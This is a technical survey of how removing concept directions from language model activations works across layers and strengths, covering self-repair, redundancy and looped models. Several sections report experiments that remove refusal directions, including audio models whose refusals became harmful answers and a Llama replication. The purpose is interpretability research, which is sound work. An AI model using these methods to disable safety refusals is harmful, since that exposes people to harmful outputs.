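A direction can also separate the classes well and still be a poor estimate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared its difference of means with a direction from ridge regression, a classifier-like method that penalises large weights. Both separated the test items about equally well. But the estimates from the two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82 for the difference of means and only 0.29 for ridge regression.

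Henry tested whether it is better to wait until a direction has stopped turning before removing it. The test compared removal just after each zone, at what the paper calls the handoff layer, with removal at the zone's peak, and measured the separation that remained at the final layer. Removal at the handoff layer left less separation in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, it left less in only 263 cases (53%), which is indistinguishable from chance. The advantage came from intervening later, not from any special property of the layer where the direction settles.

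Most of these tests also removed directions at more than one layer in the same run. In 380 of the 493 cases, the concept had more than one zone, and its directions were removed at one layer in each. In a more detailed test on three models, Henry removed the directions separately as well as together. The deepest site had the largest effect on final separation in 40 of 42 cases.

The last row of the five-layer table shows why final separation makes late removal look more effective. The component left at the end of the stream is 6 after the earliest removal and 0 after any removal from layer 3 on. But the output score recovers when the removal comes after layers 4 and 5 have used the component. Final separation measures whether the model can rebuild the concept before the last layer, and a late removal leaves it fewer layers to do that in. A sweep scored by separation can therefore give different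 results from one scored by behaviour on the same model.

Removing the direction at the handoff layers increased final separation, instead of reducing it, for 12 of 17 concepts in GPT-2 and 10 of 17 in GPT-2 Medium. No other model in the study showed this increase for any concept. The other models included some with 12 layers, like GPT-2, and some with 24, like GPT-2 Medium, so a small number of layers can't fully explain the increase.

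Arithmetically, separation could increase without the concept getting stronger, because separation is the distance between the means divided by the spread. If removal reduced the distance from 6 to 4 and the spread from 3 to 1.5, separation would rise from 2 to about 2.7. Later layers could also overcompensate for the missing component. Final separation alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

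### A failed prediction about the middle layers

Before running the main analysis, Henry predicted that the best place to remove a concept would be the middle of the range of layers over which it forms. "Best" here means the highest ratio of how much removal suppresses the concept to how much it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

The results did not support this. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, suppression hardly varied with the layer, and the damage to unrelated predictions was lowest in the late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the zone. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma models. Henry suggests that the first group stores concepts redundantly across layers and the second does not, but acknowledges that the groups also differ in age and architecture. The paper doesn't show that a model's separation profile, measured before any removal,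 can predict which group the model belongs to.

A companion study with 17 concepts instead of seven found slightly more support for the prediction, rating it partially supported. Zones were somewhat useful for choosing a region of the model, but their peaks did not identify the best layer. A zone's prominence also had no simple relation to its importance. Removing the directions of some prominent early zones had almost no effect, while removal at some faint later zones reduced separation by about 30%.

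All of this evidence concerns separation between classes. Full removal makes the class means equal at the intervention layer by construction, so the informative result is the separation afterwards, as Henry notes. The companion study ran one small test on next-token predictions. Removing the concept direction had more effect than removing random directions in 27 of 28 models, but removing it at a peak had no more effect than removing it at matched layers elsewhere. The failed prediction is therefore good evidence against choosing a layer by its separation score, but it provides little evidence about which layers a model needs to produce a given behaviour.

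### Two components of refusal in Gemma

One behaviour can depend on several directions with different profiles. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied how Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as a request for its system prompt. The directions separating each kind of prompt from neutral questions had a cosine similarity of 0.252 at layer 20, so they overlapped only a little.

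The researchers set features of a sparse autoencoder to zero instead of removing these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each kind of refusal, the researchers zeroed the 250 most closely related features at layer 9, 20 or 31. A language model then rated how fully each answer complied with the request, from 0 to 5. The table gives the change in this score on the prompts each set of features was meant to affect.

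| Layer | 9 | 20 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content features | +0.05 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| Self-reference features | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Zeroing the harmful-content features had almost no effect at layer 9, a clear effect at layer 20, and a similar one at layer 31. Zeroing the self-reference features already had an effect at layer 9, and that effect changed little at later layers. The evidence for the harmful-content pattern is stronger. At layer 20, the 95% interval is 0.30 to 1.50 for the harmful-content features and −0.15 to 0.55 for the self-reference features. Each estimate is based on only 10 to 20 prompts, so the apparent decline in the self-reference effect from 0.35 to 0.20 could easily be noise.

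The self-reference profile also depends on the measure used. On questions about the model, removing the direction at layer 20 cut the refusal rate measured by phrase matching from 100% to 35% but barely changed the compliance score. The judge labeled fewer answers as formal refusals (40%, down from 65%) and more as evasive (50%, up from 35%), so the model often still avoided the question, but in different words.

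The different profiles could come from two separate mechanisms of refusal or from two detectors that feed one shared mechanism. Khindkar and Povarova take them as evidence for separate mechanisms. But detection of self-reference might be complete by layer 9 and detection of harmful content by layer 20, and both could still feed the same later layers. Zeroing the harmful-content features at layer 31 also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal share some processing late in the network.

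### Sweeps that add a vector

Many layer sweeps add a vector instead of removing a component, and their profiles cannot be substituted for removal profiles. In the five-layer example, adding 6 units to a prompt without the concept raises the output score by 6 after layer 1, 2 or 3 and by 3 after layer 4, but does not change it after layer 5. Addition raises the score after layer 1, where removal had no effect, because later layers can use a component that the model itself would not yet have written.

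Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, added vectors to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters while the models answered questions such as which month comes four months after January. Some vectors changed the input, for example by moving the activation at the word "January" towards the average activation for "February". Others moved the activation at the last token towards the average for prompts that the model answers with a different month.

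Vectors applied to the input words changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while vectors applied to the last token did so mainly in the final third. The same pattern appeared with days of the week and clock arithmetic. This is probably because attention has copied the relevant information to the last token by about two thirds of the way through the layers, so later changes at the word "January" have little effect. The layers at which changing a concept affects the answer can therefore depend on which token position a researcher alters. This may well be true of removal too, but these experiments did not test it.

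Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict the best layers for adding a direction without testing every layer. The method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to an activation from an earlier layer. If the correct answer gets the highest logit, that layer already represents the answer in a form the output stage can use. Billa compared the lens's accuracy at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers with the effect of adding a difference of means there. The rank correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 over five types of question, and from 0.63 to 0.92 across all the models tested.

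Both quantities rise with depth, which accounts for part of the agreement. With depth held constant, the pooled correlation was about 0.51, and the correlation for geography questions was no longer statistically significant.

The study also found that the correct next word could be decoded many layers before adding a vector worked. For sequences such as days of the week, a small trained network could recover the correct next word from layer 5 in 91% of cases, while the logit lens recovered none before layer 18. Adding a vector had an effect at a late layer but not at the middle layer. Billa attributes this to the short path from late layers to the output, since an added vector has a reliable effect if the output stage already maps it to the right word. This explanation does not directly apply to removal. A component can matter greatly because middle layers use it to compute something else,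 even if the output stage could never turn it into a word.

### How much a peak layer establishes

In a removal sweep, the effect peaks at the layer whose direction the readout depends on most when every other layer runs normally. How precisely the sweep locates that peak depends on which layers are tested. Foo and Lee first tested layers 8, 14, 16 and 20 of Qwen2.5-Omni, and the effect was largest at 16. A denser sweep put the peak at 17 and showed that the effect was still about half as large at layer 26. Because the readout depended on the direction across a wide band of layers in the second half of the model, the peak layer alone is a poor summary.

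Another experiment tested whether the component itself accounts for the drop at layer 16. It removed the component, then added each prompt's original last-position component back along the same direction at every position. This restored 95% of the lost margin on average, while doing the same with a random direction restored none. The addition nearly undoes the removal at the last position, but at earlier positions it inserts a value that was not there. The result therefore suggests that the component at the last position was responsible for nearly all of the effect.

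However, Foo and Lee state that their results concern where the margin depends on the direction. The peak doesn't show that layer 16 or 17 computes the decision to refuse, because earlier layers may have written the component and later ones may turn it into a refusal, as in the five-layer example.

A large change in the margin doesn't always change the response either. Four of the five models in the study had similar changes in the margin at the layers below but behaved very differently. The size of the change in the fifth, Audio Flamingo 3, isn't comparable because the researchers estimated and tested its direction on the same prompts.

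| Model | Unaltered margin | Change at one layer | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0% |

Subtracting the changes from the margins would bring the margin below zero in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral but leave it positive in Ultravox and DeSTA2.5. This fits the models' behaviour, but only loosely, because the margins and the changes come from separate runs. The readout also covers only the first token of a response, and a model that opens with a compliant word can still refuse later. *Centered Ablation* reports a similar limit for removal after the last layer, which controls behaviours decided by a few tokens but only weakens those spread across a text.

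A weak effect at one layer is harder to interpret than a strong one. It could mean that the model doesn't use the direction there, or that later layers replace what the experimenter removed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 8 alone had almost no effect, but removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin nearly as much as removal at layer 16 did. This doesn't prove that the earlier layers matter, because layer 15 has a large effect by itself.

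## Removing the direction at several layers

Partial removals compound, so removing a fraction of a direction at many layers removes much more of it than the ablation strength suggests.

### How partial removals compound

Suppose that each layer adds w to the component along the concept direction, and that the experimenter then subtracts a fraction s of the total. If c(n) is the component left after layer n, the component left after the next layer is

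c(n+1) = (1 − s)(c(n) + w)

If each layer adds w to the component and a removal of strength s follows, the component levels off at w(1 − s)/s, where each removal takes away as much as the layer adds. With w = 1 and s = 0.2, this level is 4. After 30 layers, the component is just under 4, compared with 30 without any removal. Removing a fifth at every layer therefore reduces the final component by 87%. A single removal after the last layer would need a strength of 0.87 to do the same.

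The table gives the final component for three choices of layers.

| Ablation strength | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after layer 30 only | 28.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Removal after each of layers 21 to 30 | 19.6 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Removal after all 30 layers | 14.9 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If the readout is proportional to the final component, the midpoint is 0.5 for one removal at the end and about 0.05 for removal at all 30 layers. If an experimenter removed the direction at all 30 layers and tested strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the final components would be 30, 3, 1, 0.3 and 0. The effect would seem to appear abruptly somewhere below 0.25, although the component declines smoothly as strength increases. Compounding can therefore make a graded effect look all-or-nothing if the tested strengths are too far apart.

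The dose also depends on which layers write the component. At a strength of 0.2, removal at every layer halves any single contribution in about three layers. If layer 1 wrote all 30 units and later layers added none, 0.04 units would remain instead of 4. The same setting can therefore give very different doses to two concepts whose components are equally large in the unaltered model. The dose can also differ between experiments that count layers differently. Removing a fifth after the attention block and another fifth after the MLP removes 36% of the component that was present before each layer.

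Removing a direction at a strength above 1 reverses the sign of its component, so a second removal at the next layer reverses it back. If the layers wrote nothing more along the direction, a strength of 2 would make a component of 10 alternate between −10 and 10, and its final sign would depend on whether the removal was applied at an odd or even number of layers. At a strength of 1.5, the component would go from 10 to −5 to 2.5, shrinking as it alternates. Repeating the removal therefore doesn't simply push the model further towards the opposite of the concept.

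These figures are all based on the assumption that removing the direction doesn't change how much each layer writes to the stream. In a real model, layers compute their outputs from the stream, so a removal can change what later layers write. The figures are therefore a baseline to compare measurements with.

### Why removal at one layer can fail

A model may depend on a direction even if removing it at any one layer changes little. One reason is that later layers still add to the component, as they would in the unaltered model. In the 30-layer example, full removal after layer 20 leaves a final component of 10, because the last ten layers each add 1.

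Another reason is redundancy. The model may hold the same information along another direction or at another token position, so later layers can use that copy even if the removed component stays absent. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their behaviour in response to the removal, which partly makes up for what the model lost.

An experimenter can tell these apart by recording more than the final answer. One test is to save the outputs of later components during a normal run, then substitute them during the run with the direction removed, so that those components cannot respond to the removal. When only one of these possibilities is present, the results should be as follows.

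| Measurement | Rewriting | Redundancy | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction at later layers | Returns | Stays low | May return |
| Outputs of later components | Normal | Normal | Different from normal |
| Holding later components at their normal outputs | Changes nothing | Changes nothing | Makes the damage worse |
| Removing the same direction at later layers too | Increases the effect | Adds little | Helps if the repair uses that direction |

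Any one removal can involve all three, and few experiments include every measurement in the table.

### Rewriting in models that repeat their layers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times for each token, so later passes can restore what an experimenter removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two such models. One, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times, and its developers trained it to predict the next word from the state at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid derived directions for individual words from the average effect that small changes in an activation have on a later state, rather than from a difference of means.

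One test checked whether the model still gave its original correct answer to a question after the direction for the concept the question depended on was removed. Removing the direction in a band of layers in loops 2, 3 and 4 left 71% of the answers correct. Removing it in loop 2 alone left all 42 correct. Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer, so the effect of removal across the three loops was specific to the concept.

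The concept probably recovers because each loop works it out afresh. Wang and Reid traced the concept "Italy" through a question that asks for the currency of a country shaped like a boot without naming it. Loops 2 and 3 both represented Italy, but a linear map fitted between them did not carry the concept across. Loop 2 appears to convert its results into a state close to an output, which loop 3 then converts back into its own internal form. Loop 3 does this in the unaltered model too, so the recovery looks like rewriting rather than self-repair. Holding loop 3 at its normal outputs would be the direct way to rule out self-repair.

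In a related experiment, Wang and Reid exchanged one concept for another of the same kind and counted how often the answer changed to match. Making the exchange in loops 2 to 4 changed 38% of the answers, compared with 21% for loop 2 alone, 29% for loop 3 alone and 25% for loop 4 alone. When an exchange in loop 2 failed, the new answer's median rank among all possible next words fell from 7 at the end of that loop to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. When an exchange in loop 4 failed, the original answer already ranked first as the loop began, and the new one reached a median rank of only 11. An intervention at a single point can therefore fail because it comes early enough for the model to rebuild the original content, or because it comes after the answer is largely settled.

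In the other looped model, Huginn-0125, rewritten content can come from the encoded prompt, which the model receives again each time it repeats a block of four layers. The block ran 16 times in these tests, and the unspoken answer to a question stayed readable throughout because the model recomputed it from this input each time. When Wang and Reid cut off the input from the eighth repetition, the answer's median rank dropped from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000, which is chance. When they substituted the input of a different prompt, the model answered the new prompt in all 30 tests.

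Attention lets every layer of a transformer read the activations at earlier tokens, which still hold much of the information in the prompt. If an experimenter removes a direction only at the last token, a later layer could use those activations to rebuild the missing component. Removing the direction at every token position makes this harder, but leaves intact any information that the tokens hold along other directions.

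### Redundant copies

Redundant copies can each look unimportant when removed alone, even if none of the other components reacts to the removal. Khemais proves this for an idealised model in which several components each add to the readout, and the sign of the total gives the answer. Suppose that for one input, three components contribute −0.5 each and a constant contributes 0.5. The total is −1, so the answer is No. Removing one component raises the total to −0.5, which still gives No, but removing all three raises it to 0.5, which gives Yes.

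The theorem distinguishes ablation from patching, which replaces a component's contribution with the one it makes on another input. If each component contributes 1 on an input the model answers Yes, replacing any one of the three −0.5 contributions with 1 raises the total from −1 to 0.5, which changes the answer. Every component therefore appears to control the answer under patching, although none appears to under ablation. Both results are valid because the methods depend on different quantities. Ablation depends on how much a component contributes on this input, and patching depends on how its contribution differs between the two inputs, so one effect can be small when the other is large.

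The proof shows that this pattern can occur but doesn't establish how often it does. It also depends on scoring the answer as Yes or No. Each ablation in the example changes the total by 0.5, so an experimenter who recorded the total would see all three contributions. For this kind of redundancy, ablating one layer at a time and measuring a continuous output may be enough to reveal contributions that can't be seen in a Yes-or-No score.

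Other arrangements leave no trace even in a continuous readout. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example in which the readout is

q + (1 − q)a

where q is 1 when a main component is present and 0 after its removal, and a is the activity of a backup, normally 1. While q is 1, the value of a makes no difference, so removing the backup alone has exactly the same effect as removing an irrelevant component: none. Removing the main component alone also has no effect, because the backup then supplies the missing 1. Only removing both lowers the readout to 0. Gong and colleagues use this to prove that no measurement of individual components in an unaltered model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The same reasoning applies to two directions, or to the same direction at two layers.

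Removing several directions together can overcome redundancy, but the choice of directions matters. In Ouro, Wang and Reid also removed ten directions at once in loop 2. At every layer and position in the band, they chose the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the activation. The model kept only 6 of its 42 correct answers, whereas it had kept all 42 when they removed only the concept direction. Removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers correct across the models tested.

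Wang and Reid conclude that the next loop can restore one deleted direction but not a wider part of the content. This is plausible, but the single direction represented one concept in the question, whereas the ten directions were the best available description of the whole activation and could have included the answer or other facts needed to reach it. Removing ten directions that all relate to the original concept would be a fairer test of how redundantly the model stores it.

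The contrast was also much smaller in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers. Removing the single concept direction across layers 24 to 48 preserved 72% of its correct answers, and removing ten directions preserved 64%. The drop from 42 answers to 6 in one looped model may therefore not be typical of the difference between removing one direction and removing many.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for 500 concepts to the chat model Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They divided the concepts into those it detected fairly often and those it rarely detected, and took the difference between the two groups' average vectors as a direction. For the detectable concepts, replacing only the component along this direction with one from the other group lowered the detection rate from 66.1%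 to 39.0%. Keeping that component and replacing the rest of the vector lowered the rate to 44.4%. This one direction therefore accounted for about as much of the detection as all the others together, though neither part accounted for all of it.

The same study found that different concept vectors activated different features shortly after layer 37, but that these features acted on a common set of later-layer features. If a concept has many early representations that feed into a single later representation, removing one direction might have little effect at an early layer and much more at a later one. The study added vectors instead of removing them, so this remains a hypothesis.

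### Self-repair as a response to removal

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described self-repair in language models, which they called the Hydra effect. According to Khemais, they found that removing an attention layer caused later layers to change their behaviour and compensate.

A small change to the earlier arithmetic shows how this differs from rewriting. Suppose each layer writes 1 − 0.1c, where c is the component it receives, so a layer writes less when more of the component is already present. In the unaltered model, the component levels off at 10, where the layers write nothing more. If an experimenter removes it completely at one layer, the next layers start writing again, and after ten layers the component is back to 6.5. If those layers had kept their normal outputs of 0, the component would have stayed at 0.

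The layers' response also weakens the effect of repeated partial removal. Suppose the component starts at 10 and the experimenter removes a fifth of its current value at each of ten layers. If the layers kept their normal outputs, 1.1 would remain, but with responsive layers 3.1 remains. Calculations that assume fixed outputs therefore overestimate the effect of partial removal in a model with self-repair.

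The best-studied case is an attention circuit in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 144 attention heads. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified three heads that do most of the copying of the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that take over if these three fail. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, although those heads normally contributed 2.52 to it directly.

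The direct contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the documented backup group. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three main heads and the eight backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 they got by adding up the effects of removing each head alone.

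That excess alone wouldn't prove self-repair, because the equation for a dormant backup produces the same pattern even if the backup's activity doesn't change. Gong and colleagues therefore also ran the substitution test. After removing the main heads, they held the eight backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Part of the preserved performance therefore came from the backups' response to the removal.

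In the test most relevant to ablation strength, they scaled down the output of the three main heads in steps instead of removing it all at once.

| Share of the main heads' output removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2.583 | 2.502 | 2.441 | 2.398 | 2.357 |
| Size of backup heads' output, relative to normal | 1.000 | 1.038 | 1.077 | 1.114 | 1.150 |
| Further loss from removing a backup head | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

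The backup heads' output grew almost in proportion to the damage, with no sign of a threshold, while the output of randomly chosen heads grew by at most 0.6%. Completely removing one, two or all three main heads increased the backups' output by 3.1%, 8.2% and 15.0%. In this circuit, repair therefore increased gradually with both the strength of the removal and the number of heads removed.

These results concern whole attention heads in one small model, not the removal of a concept direction from the residual stream. A model might respond differently to removing a direction, especially if the removal covers the layers where the backups write. The evidence beyond this circuit is also weaker. Across twelve combinations of circuit and prompt type in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's score on their method for finding backups with the amount of repair the head provided. The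 rank correlation was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.123.

Some apparent self-repair comes from normalisation rather than from backup components. Most models rescale the stream before each block, so removing one of its components makes the others larger. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Without its first component it becomes (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1), so the second component has grown by a quarter although no layer changed its output. When Gong and colleagues kept this rescaling at its normal values, the documented backups retained about 80% of the increase in their importance, so normalisation explains only a small part of their response.

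### What a band of layers adds

Removing one direction at full strength across a band of layers leaves a component of 0 after the last layer, as does removing it at the last layer alone, provided the layers' writes don't change. The earlier removals make a difference only by changing the input to layers inside the band. Extending the band to later layers is therefore more useful than extending it to earlier ones for preventing layers from writing the direction back. This fits Henry's finding that the deepest of several removal sites nearly always had the largest effect on final separation.

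Removing a direction at more layers does not always increase the effect, and the looped model Huginn is another example. Wang and Reid divided the later part of its computation into three stretches. Removing a concept's direction in the last stretch alone left 17 of 28 answers correct, the same number as removing it in all three.

Foo and Lee removed the direction jointly at layers 8 to 15 of Qwen2.5-Omni, which changed the refusal margin by −6.01. This was 85% of the effect of removing it at layer 16 alone in the same run.

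Foo and Lee mention self-repair as one possible reason the band had so much more effect than layer 8 alone. Ordinary rewriting would also produce this result, and it would also occur if only the last layer or two of the band mattered. A more informative band would stop at layer 13, just before the effect of single-layer removals starts to rise steeply. If removing the direction at layers 8 to 13 together had a large effect, while removing it at any one of them had little, that would show joint dependence.

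An informal replication of Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers. It first removed each layer's direction on its own to find the layer with the greatest effect. It then compared removing each layer's own direction at all 32 layers with doing so at every layer except that one. A refusal score computed from the model's logits averaged −0.98 with all layers included and −0.96 with that layer left out, which is essentially no difference.

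This result supports the conclusion that the removal doesn't need to include any particular layer. It doesn't establish the replication's broader claim that refusal is redundant across layers and no single layer is necessary. If neighbouring layers have similar directions, removal after the next layer deletes most of what the skipped layer wrote, and only that next layer has read it. A layer could therefore be the main source of the component and still make no difference when skipped. Testing whether the model needs that layer's contribution would require removing only that contribution from the stream.

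### One direction for all layers or one for each

The audio study and the skip-layer test used a separate direction for each layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction everywhere. The two methods leave different parts of the concept behind. Suppose a two-dimensional stream contains (5, 1) after layer 1, and the concept direction is (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 2. Removing the layer 1 direction leaves (0, 1), and layer 2 then adds (2, 0), which gives (2, 1).

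Removing (1, 0) again after layer 2 leaves (0, 1), which still has a component of 0.8 along layer 2's direction. Removing layer 2's own direction instead leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along layer 2's direction but has a component of 0.8 along layer 1's. Layer 2 wrote that component back, and the second removal deleted only part of it. Which choice has the greater effect depends on which direction the later layers read.

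A separate direction for each layer matches how that layer represents the concept. However, early layers may not yet have formed the concept, so their directions may reflect only differences in wording. Researchers also usually estimate all the directions in the unaltered model. Removing the direction at one layer may change the difference between the class means at the next, so that the direction estimated earlier no longer matches it. Researchers could avoid this by estimating each direction only after applying the removals at all earlier layers.

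In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replication, removing the strongest layer's direction at all 32 layers lowered the refusal score to −3.67, compared with −0.98 when a separate direction was removed at each layer. Phrase matching did not detect this difference because it classed nearly every response as a non-refusal under both approaches. The comparison covers only one behaviour in one model, and the separate directions included those from early layers, where the estimates were probably poor.

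A shared direction can work even where it doesn't closely match the local one. Foo and Lee estimated a direction for layer 16 by giving their prompts to the language model as text instead of speech. Its cosine similarity with the direction estimated from speech was 0.76. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction, although geometrically it should leave about 65% of the distance between the speech class means. Later layers must therefore depend mostly on what the two directions share. Removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction.

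How researchers clean up a direction also affects how much of the concept remains after they remove it. Tagliabue and colleagues computed a difference of means for pain at each layer, then removed from it enough of the main directions of variation among their control sentences to account for half of the variance. This makes the direction less likely to reflect unrelated features of the text. But fully removing the cleaned direction leaves the discarded part of the difference in place, so the class means remain unequal even at the extraction layer. If the discarded part accounts for half of the difference's squared length, removal shortens the distance between the means by only 29%. The concept can therefore remain partly readable without any rewriting or self-repair.

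### Different strengths at different layers

An experimenter can also choose a different strength for each layer. If s(k) is the strength at layer k and the model has N layers, the removals multiply whatever layer k writes by

(1 − s(k)) × (1 − s(k+1)) × … × (1 − s(N))

The average strength therefore describes the dose poorly. The table shows this for the earlier five-layer example, where layers 2 and 3 write the component, layers 4 and 5 read it, and the output score is normally 6. The strengths in each row add up to 0.5.

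| Strengths | Component at the end of the stream | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 after layer 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 after layer 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 after layer 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 after layer 3 and 0.25 after layer 4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

As with full removal, intervening after layer 3 or after layer 4 leaves the same final component but different output scores. Spreading the removal across layers reduces the output less than a single removal after layer 3, so dividing a fixed total among more layers doesn't necessarily make the removal more effective.

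Layer-specific strengths are useful when the component is much larger at some layers than at others, or when an experimenter wants to skip layers where removal does more harm than good. They are less useful for finding out which layers matter. If the experimenter adjusts the strengths to maximize the effect, a layer may end up with a low strength only because removal at a neighbouring layer already has the same effect. A strength of 0.5 at one layer and strengths of 0.29 at two successive layers both leave about half of the component written by earlier layers, so very different sets of strengths can give similar results.

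## How the output changes as ablation strength rises

Ablating a direction at a single point shrinks the activation's component along it linearly as strength rises. The output usually changes nonlinearly, because the altered activation still passes through the remaining layers, the conversion into logits and the softmax. When the ablation comes after the last layer, only the logit conversion and softmax remain, and a short formula gives the effect exactly.

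### The exact effect at the last layer

To turn the last activation h into logits, most current models rescale it to a standard length, multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and multiply the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Let A stand for the gain and the matrix together, d for the number of coordinates in h, and κ for the cosine between h and the concept direction u. *Centered Ablation* derives the effect of ablation in three steps:

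1. The rescaling divides h by its length |h| and multiplies it by √d, so the logits are √d Ah/|h|.
2. Ablation replaces h with h' = h − s(h·u)u. Since A is linear, Ah' = Ah − s(h·u)f, where f = Au.
3. The rescaling now divides by |h'| instead of |h|. Writing τ for |h|/|h'| and κ|h| for h·u gives

logits after ablation = τ × (logits before ablation − s√d κ f)

The vector f has one entry for each token and is the same for every prompt. It determines which tokens gain and which lose, while κ determines how strongly ablation acts on a particular prompt. Inside the brackets, every logit changes linearly with s.

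The factor τ equals 1/√(1 − s(2 − s)κ²). It is positive, so it doesn't change which token has the highest logit. It is largest at s = 1, where the activation is shortest, and returns to 1 at s = 2, where the reflected activation has its original length. When the cosine κ is 0.25, the maximum of τ is only 1.03.

Suppose a model is choosing between "sad" and "calm" in a story. The logit of "sad" is 3 higher, and ablating a sadness direction at full strength lowers this margin by 4. With 4,096 coordinates and a cosine of 0.25, this happens if the two words' entries in f differ by 0.25, since √4,096 = 64 and 64 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 4. Leaving out τ, the margin at strength s is 3 − 4s.

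| Ablation strength | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of "sad" over "calm" | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Probability of "sad" | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Greedy choice | sad | sad | tie | calm | calm |

Including τ would change these probabilities by about 0.01 at most. As ablation strength rises, the margin falls steadily, the probability follows part of an S-shaped curve, and the greedy choice changes once, at a strength of 0.75.

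The midpoint also depends on the readout. The margin is halfway through its fall from 3 to −1 at a strength of 0.5. The probability is halfway through its fall at about 0.64, and the greedy choice switches at 0.75. All three midpoints describe the same intervention on the same word, so a difference between two published midpoints may come from the readouts rather than the models.

A prompt's threshold is its initial margin divided by the amount that full ablation subtracts from it. If the cosine in the example were 0.125, the margin would be 3 − 2s, and "sad" would remain the greedy choice even at full strength. The same thing may have happened in Llama-3.2-3B, which still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal after full ablation at the last layer. Ablation could still have changed the logits, because a margin can shrink a great deal without changing sign.

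Across the whole vocabulary, the greedy choice can change several times as strength rises, but it never returns to an earlier token. This is because each token's logit changes linearly with strength, so any two logits cross at most once. From a single run without ablation, an experimenter can calculate the range of strengths over which each token is the greedy choice.

*Centered Ablation* used the formula to predict the first token of the altered response, correctly for 96.1% of prompts across eight models. An exact formula should predict all of them, so the misses presumably come from small numerical differences between the two computations, which matter when two tokens are almost equally likely.

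The effect is this simple only at the last layer. Attention in that layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so an edit made after the last layer can influence later tokens only through the text the model has already chosen.

### What the intermediate layers add

If the experimenter removes the direction at an earlier layer, later layers transform the altered activation before it reaches the logits. These layers can make the logits change nonlinearly with ablation strength in at least three ways, even if none of them compensates for the removal.

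Normalization slightly bends the relationship between ablation strength and the component that remains. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along the direction and a remainder of length 4. Normalization rescales the activation to length 1, which makes the component 0.60. At half strength, the raw component falls to 1.5, but the activation is also shorter, so the rescaled component is 0.35 rather than the 0.30 that a proportional drop would give. The first half of the removal therefore takes away 0.25 and the second half 0.35. The bend is smaller when the direction makes up less of the activation.

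Attention can bend the curve much more. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector, computed from the current token, and a key vector, computed from the earlier one. If the concept enters only one of these vectors, the score changes linearly with strength, apart from the effect of normalization. If it enters both and the experimenter ablates every position at strength s, the part of the score that depends on the product of the two concept components is multiplied by (1 − s)². Half strength therefore leaves a quarter of that part. At strength 2, both components change sign, so their product stays the same.

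The third cause is saturation, where an MLP unit stops responding once its input is high or low enough. The table shows two hypothetical units that take the same component as input. One responds only to the part above 2, and the other levels off at 2.

| Ablation strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unit that responds above 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
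| Unit that levels off at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first unit's output has stopped changing by a strength of 0.67, which is where the second unit's output starts to change. An experimenter who tested strengths only up to 0.5 would conclude that only the first unit depends on the direction. Real MLPs contain thousands of units with different thresholds, and their summed output may change much more smoothly than the output of any single unit.

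### A theory of steering strength

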